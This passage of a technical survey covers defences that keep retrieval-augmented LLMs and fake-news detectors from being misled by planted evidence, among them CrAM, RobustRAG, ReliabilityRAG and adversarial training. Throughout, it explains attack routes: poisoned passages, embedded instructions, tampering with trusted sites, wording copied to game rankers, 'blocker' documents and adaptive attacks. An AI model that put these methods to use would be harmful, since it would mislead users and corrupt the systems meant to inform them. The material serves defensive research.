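Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, use the scores inside the model, without retraining it. As an LLM processes a prompt, components called attention heads decide how much each token should draw on the others. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of them, and most have little to do with whether a false document misleads the model. CrAM looks for the ones that do:

1. Take a question with several genuine documents and one false document, and measure the probability $P_0$ that the model gives the false answer.
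2. Make one attention head ignore the false document, and measure the probability again as $P_1$.
3. Record the difference, $\mathrm{IE}_h = P_0 - P_1$, as the influence of head $h$.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the results over 100 questions and rank the heads. A second set of 100 questions determines how many of the top heads to adjust.
5. When a new question arrives, scale the attention of those heads by each document's credibility score.

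For the last step, CrAM stretches the scores to run from 0 to 1. If token $j$ belongs to a document with score $s_d$, and $S$ is the set of all the documents' scores, then

$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{s_d - \min S}{\max S - \min S}, \qquad a_j^{*} = \frac{a_j\,\bar{s}_j}{\sum_i a_i\,\bar{s}_i},$$

where $a_j$ is the attention that the head originally gave the token and $a_j^{*}$ is the new value. Tokens outside the documents, such as the question itself, keep a score of 1.

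Suppose the regulator's recall list scores 10, the company's statement 9 and a planted story 2. The stretched scores are 1, 0.875 and 0. A head that originally split its attention 30%, 20% and 50% among them now gives 63% to the recall list, 37% to the company's statement and none to the planted story. Heads that CrAM does not modify can still attend to the story.

The formula always reduces the weight of the lowest-scoring document to zero in the chosen heads, however good that document is. If three honest documents scored 10, 9 and 8, the one scoring 8 would get no weight in those heads. That could lower clean accuracy.

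Deng and colleagues tested CrAM on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA. Each question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false article written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer. For the "ideal" column, the researchers scored every genuine passage 10 and every false article 1. For the last three columns, GPT-3.5 scored the documents.

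| Model and questions | No false article | False article, no defence | CrAM, ideal scores | Scores in the prompt | Low scorers removed | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, NQ | 27.6 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, NQ | 28.9 | 11.9 | 33.6 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, NQ | 33.1 | 16.0 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 55.3 | 25.0 | 52.9 | 29.7 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
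| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 62.5 | 28.0 | 59.9 | 20.5 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 36.8 | 64.4 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 62.2 |

With ideal credibility scores, CrAM recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and sometimes did better than the model did without a false article. The false articles often mentioned the correct answer in order to deny it, which probably helped the model find it. When Deng and colleagues blanked out those mentions, CrAM's accuracy fell below the level without a false article in most cases. A filter with ideal credibility scores would do about as well as CrAM, since it would remove only the false article.

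GPT-3.5's scores were noisier, with an AUC of 0.80 for telling genuine documents from false ones. CrAM still beat removal in all six rows, but only by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 questions, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from having a usable score, and CrAM's more complex way of using it added a little.

GPT-3.5 rated each text from its own knowledge, without information about the publisher, so this test provides little evidence of how well source ratings would work. Like RevPRAG, CrAM requires access to the model's internals. None of the tests covered here used CrAM or CAG to label posts as rumours or hate speech.

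### A fake-news detector that combines several scores

Bukke, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection*, built source ratings into a classifier called AMPEND-LS. It searches the web for evidence on a news article and gives each document a reliability score:

$$R = \lambda_1 s_1 + \lambda_2 s_2 + \lambda_3 s_3 + \lambda_4 s_4.$$

The first two terms measure how closely the document matches the claim in wording and in meaning. The third is the publisher's credibility rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, typically about 1 for high, 0.5 for unknown and 0 for low. The fourth is lower the further the document's date is from the median date of the search results, and is 0 for undated documents. Developers can tune the weights $\lambda$, which add up to 1.

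AMPEND-LS passes the best-scoring documents to a group of LLM agents, which question the claim from the viewpoints of a journalist, a lawyer, a scientist and a supervisor. An LLM then proposes a label with reasons, and a small encoder model makes the final decision. The system reached accuracies of 92.2%, 93.4% and 96.5% on three fake-news datasets, compared with 88.1%, 88.0% and 91.9% for the best competing systems.

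These results don't show how much the publisher ratings contributed, because Bukke and colleagues removed or isolated whole modules but never the ratings alone. They also planted no false evidence.

Adding the scores also lets a strong match make up for a doubtful source. With equal weights, a planted recall story on an unknown site might score 0.95 for wording, 0.95 for meaning, 0.5 for its publisher and 1 for its date, an average of 0.85. An article in a trusted newspaper that mentions the recall only briefly might score 0.6, 0.7, 1 and 0.9, an average of 0.80. The planted story would rank higher, and an attacker can easily arrange this by copying the claim's wording. Taking each article's lowest score instead, as Pan and colleagues did, would put the newspaper article first, by 0.6 to 0.5.

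### Sources that lack a fair score

A defender has to decide how to score sources that nobody has rated. If they start at a neutral 0.5, an attacker whose website gets a bad rating can move to a new address and start again at 0.5. A score of zero would prevent that but also exclude honest newcomers, such as a local paper that opened last month.

Low default scores are likely to hurt small and non-English outlets most, because volunteers in the United States are less likely to have reviewed them. Bukke and colleagues acknowledge that credibility databases may not keep up with changes in the world's media. They tested their system only on English-language datasets, so they did not measure how much honest evidence a classifier would lose in other languages.

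Schlichtkrull warns that biased estimates of trustworthiness can do harm, and says developers shouldn't use his dataset and models to design automated content moderation. AMPEND-LS takes its ratings from the same website as his dataset, so the concern about bias applies to AMPEND-LS too.

Ordinary commenters are even harder to rate. Most of the nine people who commented on the water rumour have no public record of being right or wrong about recalls. Account age is an unreliable guide, because an honest witness may have opened an account that morning and an attacker may control one that is ten years old. Source ratings are therefore better suited to fact-checkers that read web pages than to detectors that read comments.

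### Trusted sources that carry false evidence

Even an accurate credibility score describes a publisher's usual performance, and individual documents can be much worse. For example, a careful newspaper may repeat a news agency's mistake. Schlichtkrull notes that some outlets are unreliable only on particular subjects, such as healthcare or a company that advertises with them, which an overall score would not show.

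An attacker can exploit credibility weighting by getting false material onto a trusted site. If someone edits a Wikipedia page to say that the regulator has recalled the water, that claim gets Wikipedia's credibility score until another editor corrects it. If the score is high, the false claim would influence the classifier more than it would have without any defence.

Imitating a trusted source is easier than breaking into one. An attacker could copy a regulator's notice, including its logo and layout, to a website with a similar address. A program can avoid being fooled by looking up the credibility rating for the exact address from which it fetched the page. An LLM that infers the source from a name in the text lacks this protection, and a comment that quotes a made-up official notice could also mislead it.

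### Is a good source harder to fake than good text?

The main argument for source ratings is that attackers would need a credible source, which is harder to get than convincing text. An LLM can write a hundred fake recall notices in minutes, and better models will make them more convincing. But better writing doesn't get a notice onto the regulator's website or give a new site a ten-year record of accurate reporting.

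The argument for weighing evidence by its source is strongest for sites where a small group of editors controls everything published. It is much weaker for sites that let the public add material or whose owners have let the domain registration lapse. Carlini and colleagues exploited both weaknesses in a low-cost demonstration. An attacker can pick whichever page is easiest to control among those that inherit a good rating from their site, so a defender should rate user-written sections separately from edited ones and review a site's score when it changes hands.

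Background checks on sources, like fact-checks, rely on evidence that itself needs checking. If an LLM writes a background check from web pages, an attacker can publish articles that praise a false news site or accuse an honest one of fabrication. Schlichtkrull accepts that a background check can establish trust only for readers who already trust some of its sources. A short list of sources chosen by people avoids most of this problem but covers fewer of the documents that a search will find.

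## Can dividing the evidence and voting limit an attacker's influence?

Voting, unlike filters, fact-checks and source ratings, doesn't depend on judging individual items of evidence correctly. The defender splits the evidence into groups, has the classifier label the text separately with each group, and takes the label with the most votes. A planted comment can change only its own group's vote. If the attacker controls few enough items, the defender can prove that the label can't change whatever those items say, and this proof is called a certificate.

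### Deriving the guarantee

Each item of evidence goes into exactly one group, so an attacker who replaces $t$ items can affect at most $t$ groups. In the worst case, every affected vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses $t$ votes and the runner-up gains $t$, which cuts the lead by $2t$. If the winner has $N_1$ votes and the runner-up $N_2$, the label is safe when

$$N_1 - N_2 > 2t.$$

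Suppose a defender puts each of the nine comments under the bottled-water post in its own group. The classifier votes "false" on the seven comments that doubt the recall and "true" on the two that endorse it, so the label is "false" by 7 to 2. If an attacker replaces two of the doubting comments with endorsements, "false" still wins 5 to 4. If the attacker replaces three, "true" wins 5 to 4.

Deleting a comment reduces the lead by at most one vote. The label therefore stays the same after four deletions (3 to 2), and an attacker needs six to reverse it (1 to 2).

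The proof covers false comments, comments with embedded instructions and comments tuned to fool the classifier, because each comment can affect at most one vote. It assumes the worst case, so it also holds against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

However, the guarantee only means the label stays the same, not that it is correct. If seven honest commenters are wrong, the vote will be wrong too. The guarantee is also based on the number of altered items, not the number of original sources, so an attacker who alters one news agency report that three newspapers reprint has changed three votes.

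### Limiting how much one party can add

An attacker who adds six endorsements under the water post wins the vote 8 to 7 without changing any honest comments. In general, $a$ new comments can give the runner-up $a$ more votes, so the label is safe only if the lead exceeds $a$. An attacker who can post without limit can overcome any lead, so the guarantee requires a cap on how much evidence one party can supply.

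Allowing one comment per account makes an attack harder, but an attacker can open many accounts. The classifier could instead read only a fixed number of comments, such as the nine newest, but then each new comment pushes out an old one. Three new endorsements could replace three doubts and turn a 7 to 2 vote against the claim into a 5 to 4 vote for it, and nine could replace all the old comments. The defender would need a selection rule that is harder to exploit, such as one page per established publisher.

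A search returns a fixed number of results, but this doesn't limit the share that an attacker can plant. In He and colleagues' test, the attacker had planted most of the passages DEFAME retrieved, so a vote among them would probably have favoured the attacker.

### RobustRAG

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to LLMs that answer questions from retrieved documents, in a system called RobustRAG. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole system and can insert up to $k'$ passages into the top $k$ results, with any content and at any rank.

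For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a simple majority vote. Inserting $k'$ passages pushes out the $k'$ lowest-ranked ones, so the certificate counts only the votes of passages that are sure to remain. As before, it requires the winner's lead among those votes to exceed $k'$.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can handle them by counting keywords:

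1. The LLM answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know".
2. The program ignores the "I don't know" replies and extracts keywords from the others, counting each keyword once per reply.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough replies. For short answers, the threshold is the smaller of 3 and $0.2n$, where $n$ is the number of informative replies.
4. The LLM answers the question again from those keywords, without seeing any passage.

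With ten informative replies, a keyword must appear in at least two to be accepted. One planted passage can't get a new word accepted by itself, but it can supply the second mention of a word that appears in only one uncorrupted reply. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues try every combination of these borderline words and check that every resulting answer is correct. When five or fewer passages produce informative replies, a keyword needs only one mention, so the method gives little protection.

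In the other method, decoding aggregation, the LLM predicts each new token separately from each passage, and the program adds up the probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, so $k'$ planted passages can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most $k'$. If the gap is too small, the program can use the token that the LLM would choose without any documents.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages. The second figure in each cell is the certified result against one planted passage. For questions, this is the percentage that the attacker can't make the system answer wrongly. For biographies, it is the average guaranteed score out of 100.

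| Method | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA, short answers | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.0 / – | 2.0 / – | 10.0 / – | 19.6 / – |
| All passages together | 79.0 / none | 61.0 / none | 57.0 / none | 71.8 / none |
| RobustRAG, majority vote | 78.0 / 69.0 | – | – | – |
| RobustRAG, keywords | – | 64.0 / 34.0 | 56.0 / 31.0 | 62.2 / 46.4 |
| RobustRAG, decoding | – | 61.0 / 31.0 | 53.0 / 36.0 | 70.6 / 38.8 |

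The certified score for decoding on biographies is an estimate from a sample of possible answers. Each question set had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

For multiple-choice questions, the closest of these tasks to labelling a rumour, the certificate covered most of the system's correct answers. For short-answer questions, it covered little more than half of the correct answers. One likely reason is that few passages were informative. In a later test with many of the same questions, only 26% of the documents retrieved for RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, contained the correct answer word for word.

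The certified figures are worst cases, and real attacks did less damage. An instruction embedded in one passage reduced undefended Llama 2's accuracy on RealtimeQA to 1%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. With keyword aggregation, accuracy was 64% and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages rises, and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are planted.

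### The loss of clean accuracy

In Xiang and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG usually reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. The largest drop they report was seven points, for Mistral 7B with decoding aggregation on RealtimeQA. Putting three passages in each group eliminated this drop but lowered certified accuracy, because there were fewer groups to outvote the poisoned one.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on RobustRAG, found larger losses for the keyword method. Mistral 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 56.2% to 46.4%. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81.0 to 61.2 on biographies, which need much information that a list of keywords leaves out.

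### Keeping the documents that agree

Shen and colleagues' own system, ReliabilityRAG, uses the separate answers to choose documents and then lets the LLM read the chosen documents in full:

1. The LLM answers the question from each document separately.
2. A small model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
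4. The LLM reads that set together and writes the final answer.

If three documents deny the water recall and two planted ones assert it, the program keeps the three that deny it. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with ten documents, one containing an embedded instruction. The figures are accuracy for Natural Questions (NQ) and a score out of 100 for biographies.

| Method | NQ, no attack | NQ, top document poisoned | NQ, last document poisoned | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, top poisoned | Biographies, last poisoned |
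|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and results for planted false statements were similar. Its guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it depends on the model that detects contradictions. If that model made no mistakes, the largest consistent set would be exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority.

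Shen and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect model, the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the model's errors are independent. It also limits how often the model may find a contradiction between two honest documents. This limit tightens as the list gets longer, from about 6% with two planted documents out of ten to about 1.3% with ten out of fifty.

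The contradiction model scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on one designed to be difficult. Those scores don't measure the error rates that the proof limits, but they suggest that the limits would be hard to meet. In simulations with 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones, the method still worked when up to about three out of ten documents were planted. The simulations assumed independent errors, but an attacker might find wording that makes the model miss contradictions every time.

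For longer lists of documents, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two documents each, generates an answer from each sample and looks for the largest consistent set of samples. In the tests with fifty documents, each document was 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. An attacker who held the top four places would have 35% of the total sampling weight, so on average only 43% of samples would be free of the attacker's documents. In the example that Shen and colleagues work through, the guarantee requires more than half of the samples to be free of them, so it would not hold against this attacker.

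Shen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the planted document gave both the correct answer and a false one. This avoided an obvious contradiction. When the document was ranked first, it got into the final selection for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the LLM usually picked the correct answer.

They acknowledge that an attacker could write a document that looks harmless when read alone and misleads the LLM only when read beside others. Their proof doesn't cover this attack. RobustRAG avoids the problem when it puts each passage in its own group, because the LLM never reads two passages together.

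### A certificate for the embedding

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selects a group of documents by comparing embeddings, instead of asking the LLM for a separate answer from each document. It forms every possible subset of a fixed size, such as every pair, and represents each subset by the embeddings of its documents. It then looks for the smallest ball in that space that contains more than half of the subsets, and selects the subset at the ball's centre. A weighted average of the selected documents' embeddings represents the evidence for the LLM.

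If $K$ is the number of documents, $n$ the subset size and $\varepsilon$ the number of planted documents, clean subsets are in the majority when

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

Ten documents form 45 pairs. If two of the documents are planted, 28 pairs contain neither, which is a majority, but if three are planted, only 21 pairs are clean. With subsets of three, a majority is clean only if at most one of the ten documents is planted, because a larger subset is more likely to include a planted one.

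PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far planted documents can move the combined embedding, but it doesn't guarantee the answer or label. This matters for fact tampering because changing the brand name in a genuine recall notice may barely move its embedding, yet it reverses the verdict on the water rumour.

Tan and colleagues say their method doesn't need clean and planted documents to be clearly separated in the embedding space, but they assume this separation when they argue that the centre of the ball stays among the clean documents. They report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO, a set of search questions, with 20% of the retrieved documents poisoned. They designed the defence for false passages rather than embedded instructions.

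### Voting between sources

Wang, He and colleagues (a different group from the one behind GPE) apply the idea to whole sources, such as several hospitals' databases, in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026). They call their system, SecureCollaRAG, "Byzantine-tolerant", a distributed-computing term for systems that keep working when some participants behave arbitrarily.

Each source returns its best documents for a question. The program links similar documents into a network, and a trained model scores each document's credibility from its content, its place in the network and its source's record. An LLM checks documents with uncertain scores for violations of common sense. The program then discards those below a threshold and updates each source's reliability:

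$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \beta\,\rho_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{c},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average credibility of the source's latest documents and $\beta$ sets how slowly its reputation changes. If $\beta$ were 0.9, a source with a perfect record that sent only worthless documents would still have a reliability of 0.9 after one round. An attacker could exploit this by behaving well until a question mattered.

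The guarantee is that the long-run chance of accepting a malicious document is at most $e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how well the model separates malicious documents from honest ones. This limit is 5% when $\gamma$ is 3 and 37% when $\gamma$ is 1. Wang and colleagues assume that malicious sources are in the minority and don't coordinate. Fake websites run by one person would violate the second assumption.

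The table shows attack success rates for DeepSeek-V3 when it is given several sources, fewer than half of them malicious. Lower rates are better. FilterRAG, a competing defence, removes documents that contain unusually many of the question's keywords.

| Defence | Clinical notes, PoisonedRAG (%) | Clinical notes, tampering | NQ, PoisonedRAG | NQ, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 32.1 | 72.9 | 65.0 |
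| RobustRAG | 80.1 | 38.4 | 44.5 | 51.5 |
| FilterRAG | 8.5 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 42.4 |
| SecureCollaRAG | 5.2 | 5.7 | 16.1 | 27.1 |

SecureCollaRAG did best overall, but on clinical notes with Qwen2.5-14B, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 23.8% of the time against it and 14.3% against FilterRAG. The comparison put RobustRAG at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues applied it to each source's documents separately, and voting within a malicious source can't help if all of its documents are false. The success rate counts every wrong answer, including those the attack didn't cause.

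The tampering attack also weakens the case for the guarantee, which assumes that poisoned and clean documents are separable. Wang and colleagues designed the attack to produce varied documents, and found that these mixed with the clean ones much more than PoisonedRAG's did. The developers also trained their scoring model on tampered documents, so an unfamiliar kind of poisoning might be more effective.

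### What each guarantee costs

The simple vote needs one classification per group, or nine for the water post. The table compares the four systems for $k$ documents.

| System | What it guarantees | Against which attacker | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A minimum answer quality for each certified question | One who knows everything and inserts at most $k'$ passages with any content | With keywords, $k+1$ LLM calls; with decoding, about $k$ predictions per token |
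| ReliabilityRAG | A high probability that the LLM reads only honest documents | One who controls at most a fifth of the documents, if contradiction errors are rare and independent | $k+1$ LLM calls and up to $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons by a small model |
| PRA-RAG | A limit on the shift in the combined embedding | One whose planted documents leave most subsets clean | One LLM call and $k$ embeddings |
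| SecureCollaRAG | A limit on the chance of accepting a malicious document | Independent malicious sources, fewer than half of the total | At least two LLM calls, plus one for each document with an uncertain score |

Ten extra calls slow a system less than tenfold, because each processes one short passage and many can run at once. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. With ten documents, ReliabilityRAG increased Mistral 7B's typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, a far shorter delay than the LLM check in *TRIS* caused.

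### What isolation loses

Some claims can be checked only by reading two documents together. Suppose the water recall is real. The regulator's notice covers every bottle filled at a certain plant, and a page on the company's website says that this brand comes from that plant. A classifier that reads either document alone should answer "not enough information", so voting misses a recall that a classifier reading both would recognise.

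Larger groups help only if the two documents end up in the same group. If a defender splits ten documents into five random pairs, the chance of that is one in nine. Even then, only one group has the full evidence, and a lead of one vote gives no protection.

In ReliabilityRAG's final step, the model reads documents together, but in the experiments the program first removed every document that led the model to answer "I don't know" when read alone. This filter would have removed both the recall notice and the company's page.

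Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and voting on each. For the recall, the system would ask which plant fills the bottles and then whether the regulator recalled that plant's products. With ten passages for each question, the keyword method would need 22 LLM calls. An attacker would need to win only one of the two votes, and the Fact2Fiction attack already targets individual sub-questions with false passages.

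Isolation can also lose weak evidence that is convincing only when combined. Suppose the odds are initially nine to one against the water being contaminated. Nine customers independently report feeling ill, and each report doubles the odds of contamination. The probability is 18% after one report and 98% after all nine. A classifier that reads each report alone votes "not contaminated" every time, so the wrong label wins by 9 to 0. The certificate would guarantee that replacing up to four reports could not change this result, even though it is wrong.

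Adding the probabilities from each group wouldn't fix this, because every group's estimated probability of contamination is still low. Multiplying the odds would give the correct answer, but one planted report that seemed conclusive could outweigh all the others. The vote is secure because it limits each item's influence, but that limit also discards information about how strong the evidence is.

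### Abstaining when the vote is close

A defender usually sees the votes only after any attack has taken place, but the guarantee still applies. If an attacker replaced at most $t$ items, restoring the originals would also change at most $t$ items. So if the winning label leads by more than $2t$ in the observed vote, it would also have won without the attack.

The program can abstain or pass the case to a person unless the lead exceeds $2t$. An attacker within the limit can then block a verdict but can't reverse it. A text is sure to get a verdict during such an attack only if its lead was more than $4t$ beforehand. The table applies these thresholds to nine comments and two labels.

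| Replacements allowed for | Closest vote that gets a verdict | Closest original vote that an attacker can't block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 7 to 2 |
| 2 | 7 to 2 | 9 to 0 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | None |
| 4 | 9 to 0 | None |

The original 7 to 2 vote on the water rumour produces a verdict if the defender allows for two replaced votes, but not for three. Allowing for more replacements makes verdicts safer but sends more honest disagreements to reviewers. It also makes it easier for an attacker to block a verdict. If the defender allows for two, an attacker can force a review by replacing one "doubt" vote, which makes the vote 6 to 3.

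An attacker who wants a rumour to spread may only need to prevent a verdict. Tan and colleagues describe an attack by Shafran and colleagues in which one planted "blocker" document makes an LLM refuse to answer a question. RobustRAG limits this attack because it doesn't count "I don't know" replies, so a blocker can block only the answer from its own group.

A close vote can also reflect a real disagreement. Shen and colleagues suggest that when several large sets of documents are each internally consistent, a future system could summarise the different views or ask the user to clarify the question. RobustRAG's decoding method can instead use what the LLM learned in training, though that is a poor substitute for a reviewer when the subject is recent.

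## Can a model be trained to resist misleading evidence?

Developers can train a classifier on poisoned evidence paired with correct labels, so that it learns not to be misled. This method, called adversarial training, changes the classifier itself, whereas voting only limits how much each item of evidence counts. Adversarial training has worked well against attacks similar to those used in training, but it is less dependable against unfamiliar ones and may also teach a model to reject true corrections.

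### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss, where the loss on one example is $-\log p(y \mid s, C; \theta)$ and $C$ is the set of evidence. The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Adversarial training replaces the original evidence with the most harmful evidence an attacker could produce:

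$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,C,y)}\left[\max_{C' \in \mathcal{A}(C)} -\log p(y \mid s, C'; \theta)\right]$$

The set $\mathcal{A}(C)$ contains every version of the evidence that the attacker could create within stated limits, such as adding at most six comments. The inner maximization finds the version that misleads the classifier most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the damage.

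Nobody can search every possible set of comments, so developers use a small sample. For the bottled-water rumour, one round of training could go like this:

1. An LLM writes three sets of comments endorsing the false recall.
2. The classifier labels the post with each set. It gives the correct label, "false", a probability of 90% with the original comments, but 70%, 40% and 20% with the three polluted sets. The losses are 0.11, 0.36, 0.92 and 1.61.
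3. The program selects the third polluted set, which has the highest loss.
4. It trains the classifier on the post with that set. The label is still "false", because comments can't change whether a recall took place.
5. The probability of "false" rises from 20% to, say, 35%. In the next round, the LLM writes new comments against the updated classifier.

A classifier trained only on polluted examples may learn to treat endorsements as a sign of falsehood, and then mislabel posts about real recalls. Developers can reduce this risk by training on both clean and polluted examples.

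### Detectors trained on malicious comments

Le and colleagues built the attacking half of this process in 2020. Their program, MALCOM, learned to write comments from a fake-news detector's error signal, while a second component kept the comments fluent and on topic. On newly published articles with no other comments, it made detectors it had not trained against label the articles "real" about 90% of the time. Against a detector it had trained against, adding eight malicious comments to twenty genuine ones succeeded at least 80% of the time. Le and colleagues suggested training detectors on such comments but left the experiment to future work.

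*CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tried a version of this with comments written by LLMs. Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen-32B wrote three types of comment: fact distortion, which invents details; logical confusion, which draws faulty conclusions; and emotional manipulation, which uses fear or outrage. The detector encodes the article and each comment with BERT, then combines the encodings to classify the article as "real" or "fake".

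After each pass through the training data, the program tests the detector separately on each type of comment. It calculates a vulnerability score from the accuracy $a_j$ and the average loss $\ell_j$ on type $j$, and uses the scores to divide the next pass's comments among the types:

$$q_j = e^{-\ell_j}, \qquad s_j = -a_j \log q_j - (1-a_j)\log(1-q_j), \qquad p_j = \frac{s_j + 1}{\sum_k (s_k + 1)}.$$

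A type on which the detector often makes confident mistakes gets a high score and therefore a larger share $p_j$.

Tong and colleagues compared CogniDir with five other detectors on two Chinese datasets and one English one. The table shows how many F1 points (on a 100-point scale) each detector lost to malicious comments and then regained through robust training.

| Detector | Weibo16, lost / won back | Weibo20, lost / won back | RumourEval-19, lost / won back |
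|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 17.5 / 1.8 | 32.7 / 2.8 | 24.1 / 28.0 |
| Dual-CAN | 52.9 / 21.2 | 43.6 / 14.4 | 25.1 / 16.9 |
| GenFEND | 33.7 / 28.9 | 25.2 / 12.1 | 20.6 / 15.0 |
| L-Defense | 17.6 / 5.3 | 19.4 / 3.6 | 26.7 / 36.6 |
| ARG | 26.5 / 20.1 | 23.6 / 22.7 | 27.2 / 16.9 |
| CogniDir | 16.3 / 15.3 | 20.8 / 21.9 | 27.0 / 26.0 |

Robust training helped every detector on every dataset, but by very different amounts. CogniDir had the highest F1 at every stage. On Weibo16, it scored 0.955 with the original comments, 0.792 with malicious ones before robust training, and 0.945 with malicious ones afterward. It recovered 94% of what it had lost, compared with 86% for GenFEND and 10% for dEFEND. Emotional manipulation was the most successful type of attack before training. During training, the detector's accuracy rose from 59% to 82% on emotional manipulation and from 82% to 90% on fact distortion.

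It is less clear that CogniDir's method of dividing the comments helps. Tong and colleagues report that replacing it with a more standard formula (softmax) lowered the score on Weibo16 from 0.945 to 0.855. But the two formulas give similar shares unless the vulnerability scores are far apart. With the accuracies at the start of training (82%, 69% and 59%) and assumed losses of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, CogniDir's formula would give the three types 30%, 33% and 37% of the comments. Each article has only six comments to allocate, so after rounding, both formulas would give each type two. Unless the real losses were much further apart, the choice of formula can't easily explain a gap of nine points.

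### Did the detectors learn a shortcut?

Some detectors scored higher with malicious comments after training than they had with genuine comments before it. CogniDir did so on Weibo20, and dEFEND and L-Defense did on RumourEval-19. RumourEval-19 has only 55 test articles, so a few articles could account for those two results. But the detectors may also have learned to infer the correct label from some feature of the malicious comments.

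Tong and colleagues looked for one such shortcut. When Qwen-32B wrote all the malicious comments for training and testing, CogniDir scored 0.924 on RumourEval-19, well above its 0.822 with genuine comments. They suspected that the detector had learned to recognise Qwen's style, and used three LLMs in the main experiment to make this harder. The score fell to 0.812. However, the same three LLMs wrote the comments for training and testing, so the detector could still have learned features common to all three.

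Mixing LLMs leaves another possible shortcut. The comments are meant to mislead, so they cast doubt on real articles and support fake ones. A detector could do well by choosing the opposite of what the comments suggest, without learning to judge the article. Under the water post, it would correctly answer "false" when the attacker's comments endorsed the recall, but it would also answer "false" if the recall were real and honest customers confirmed it.

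Testing the trained detector on the original comments would show how much the training reduced its accuracy on clean data, but Tong and colleagues report no such score. Testing it on a mixture of honest and malicious comments would be even better, since a platform rarely knows which kind it has.

### LLMs trained on fabricated documents

An LLM that answers from retrieved documents can be trained similarly. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains two models against each other. The attacker, based on Mistral 7B, writes false documents, and the answering model, based on Llama 2 7B, is trained to answer correctly despite them.

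The answering model first goes through ordinary fine-tuning on questions with documents. Each adversarial round then has four steps:

1. The attacker reads a question and a genuine document, and writes several misleading documents in a similar style.
2. The program measures how unlikely each misleading document makes the correct answer, using the answering model's perplexity. For a one-token answer, perplexity is one divided by its probability, so a document that cuts the probability from 50% to 10% raises perplexity from 2 to 10.
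3. The attacker trains on the most and least misleading documents for each question. It uses direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a preferred text more likely and a rejected one less likely.
4. The updated attacker adds new false documents to the genuine ones and shuffles the list. The answering model trains on this list with the correct answer.

This method approximates the inner maximum more closely than CogniDir's does, because step 3 lets the attacker learn from what misleads the current model. CogniDir only changes the mix of comments that LLMs have already written.

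The answering model's loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, D') + \alpha \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(\cdot \mid a_{<t}, q, D)\ \Vert\ P(\cdot \mid a_{<t}, q, D')\big].$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer, $D$ is the original list of documents and $D'$ is the polluted one. The first part rewards the correct answer. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to penalise the model when the false documents change its predictions. The setting $\alpha$ controls the size of this penalty, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.2.

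Without the second part, the best score on Natural Questions was about five points lower. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the score fell in every round, so developers have to set the penalty carefully.

In the tests, each question came with five retrieved documents and five false ones. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained an accepted answer. Mixtral-8×7B wrote the false documents except where the heading names Llama 3 70B. Zhu and colleagues didn't use the PopQA question set in training. RetRobust is a larger model (13 billion parameters) that other researchers trained to ignore irrelevant documents.

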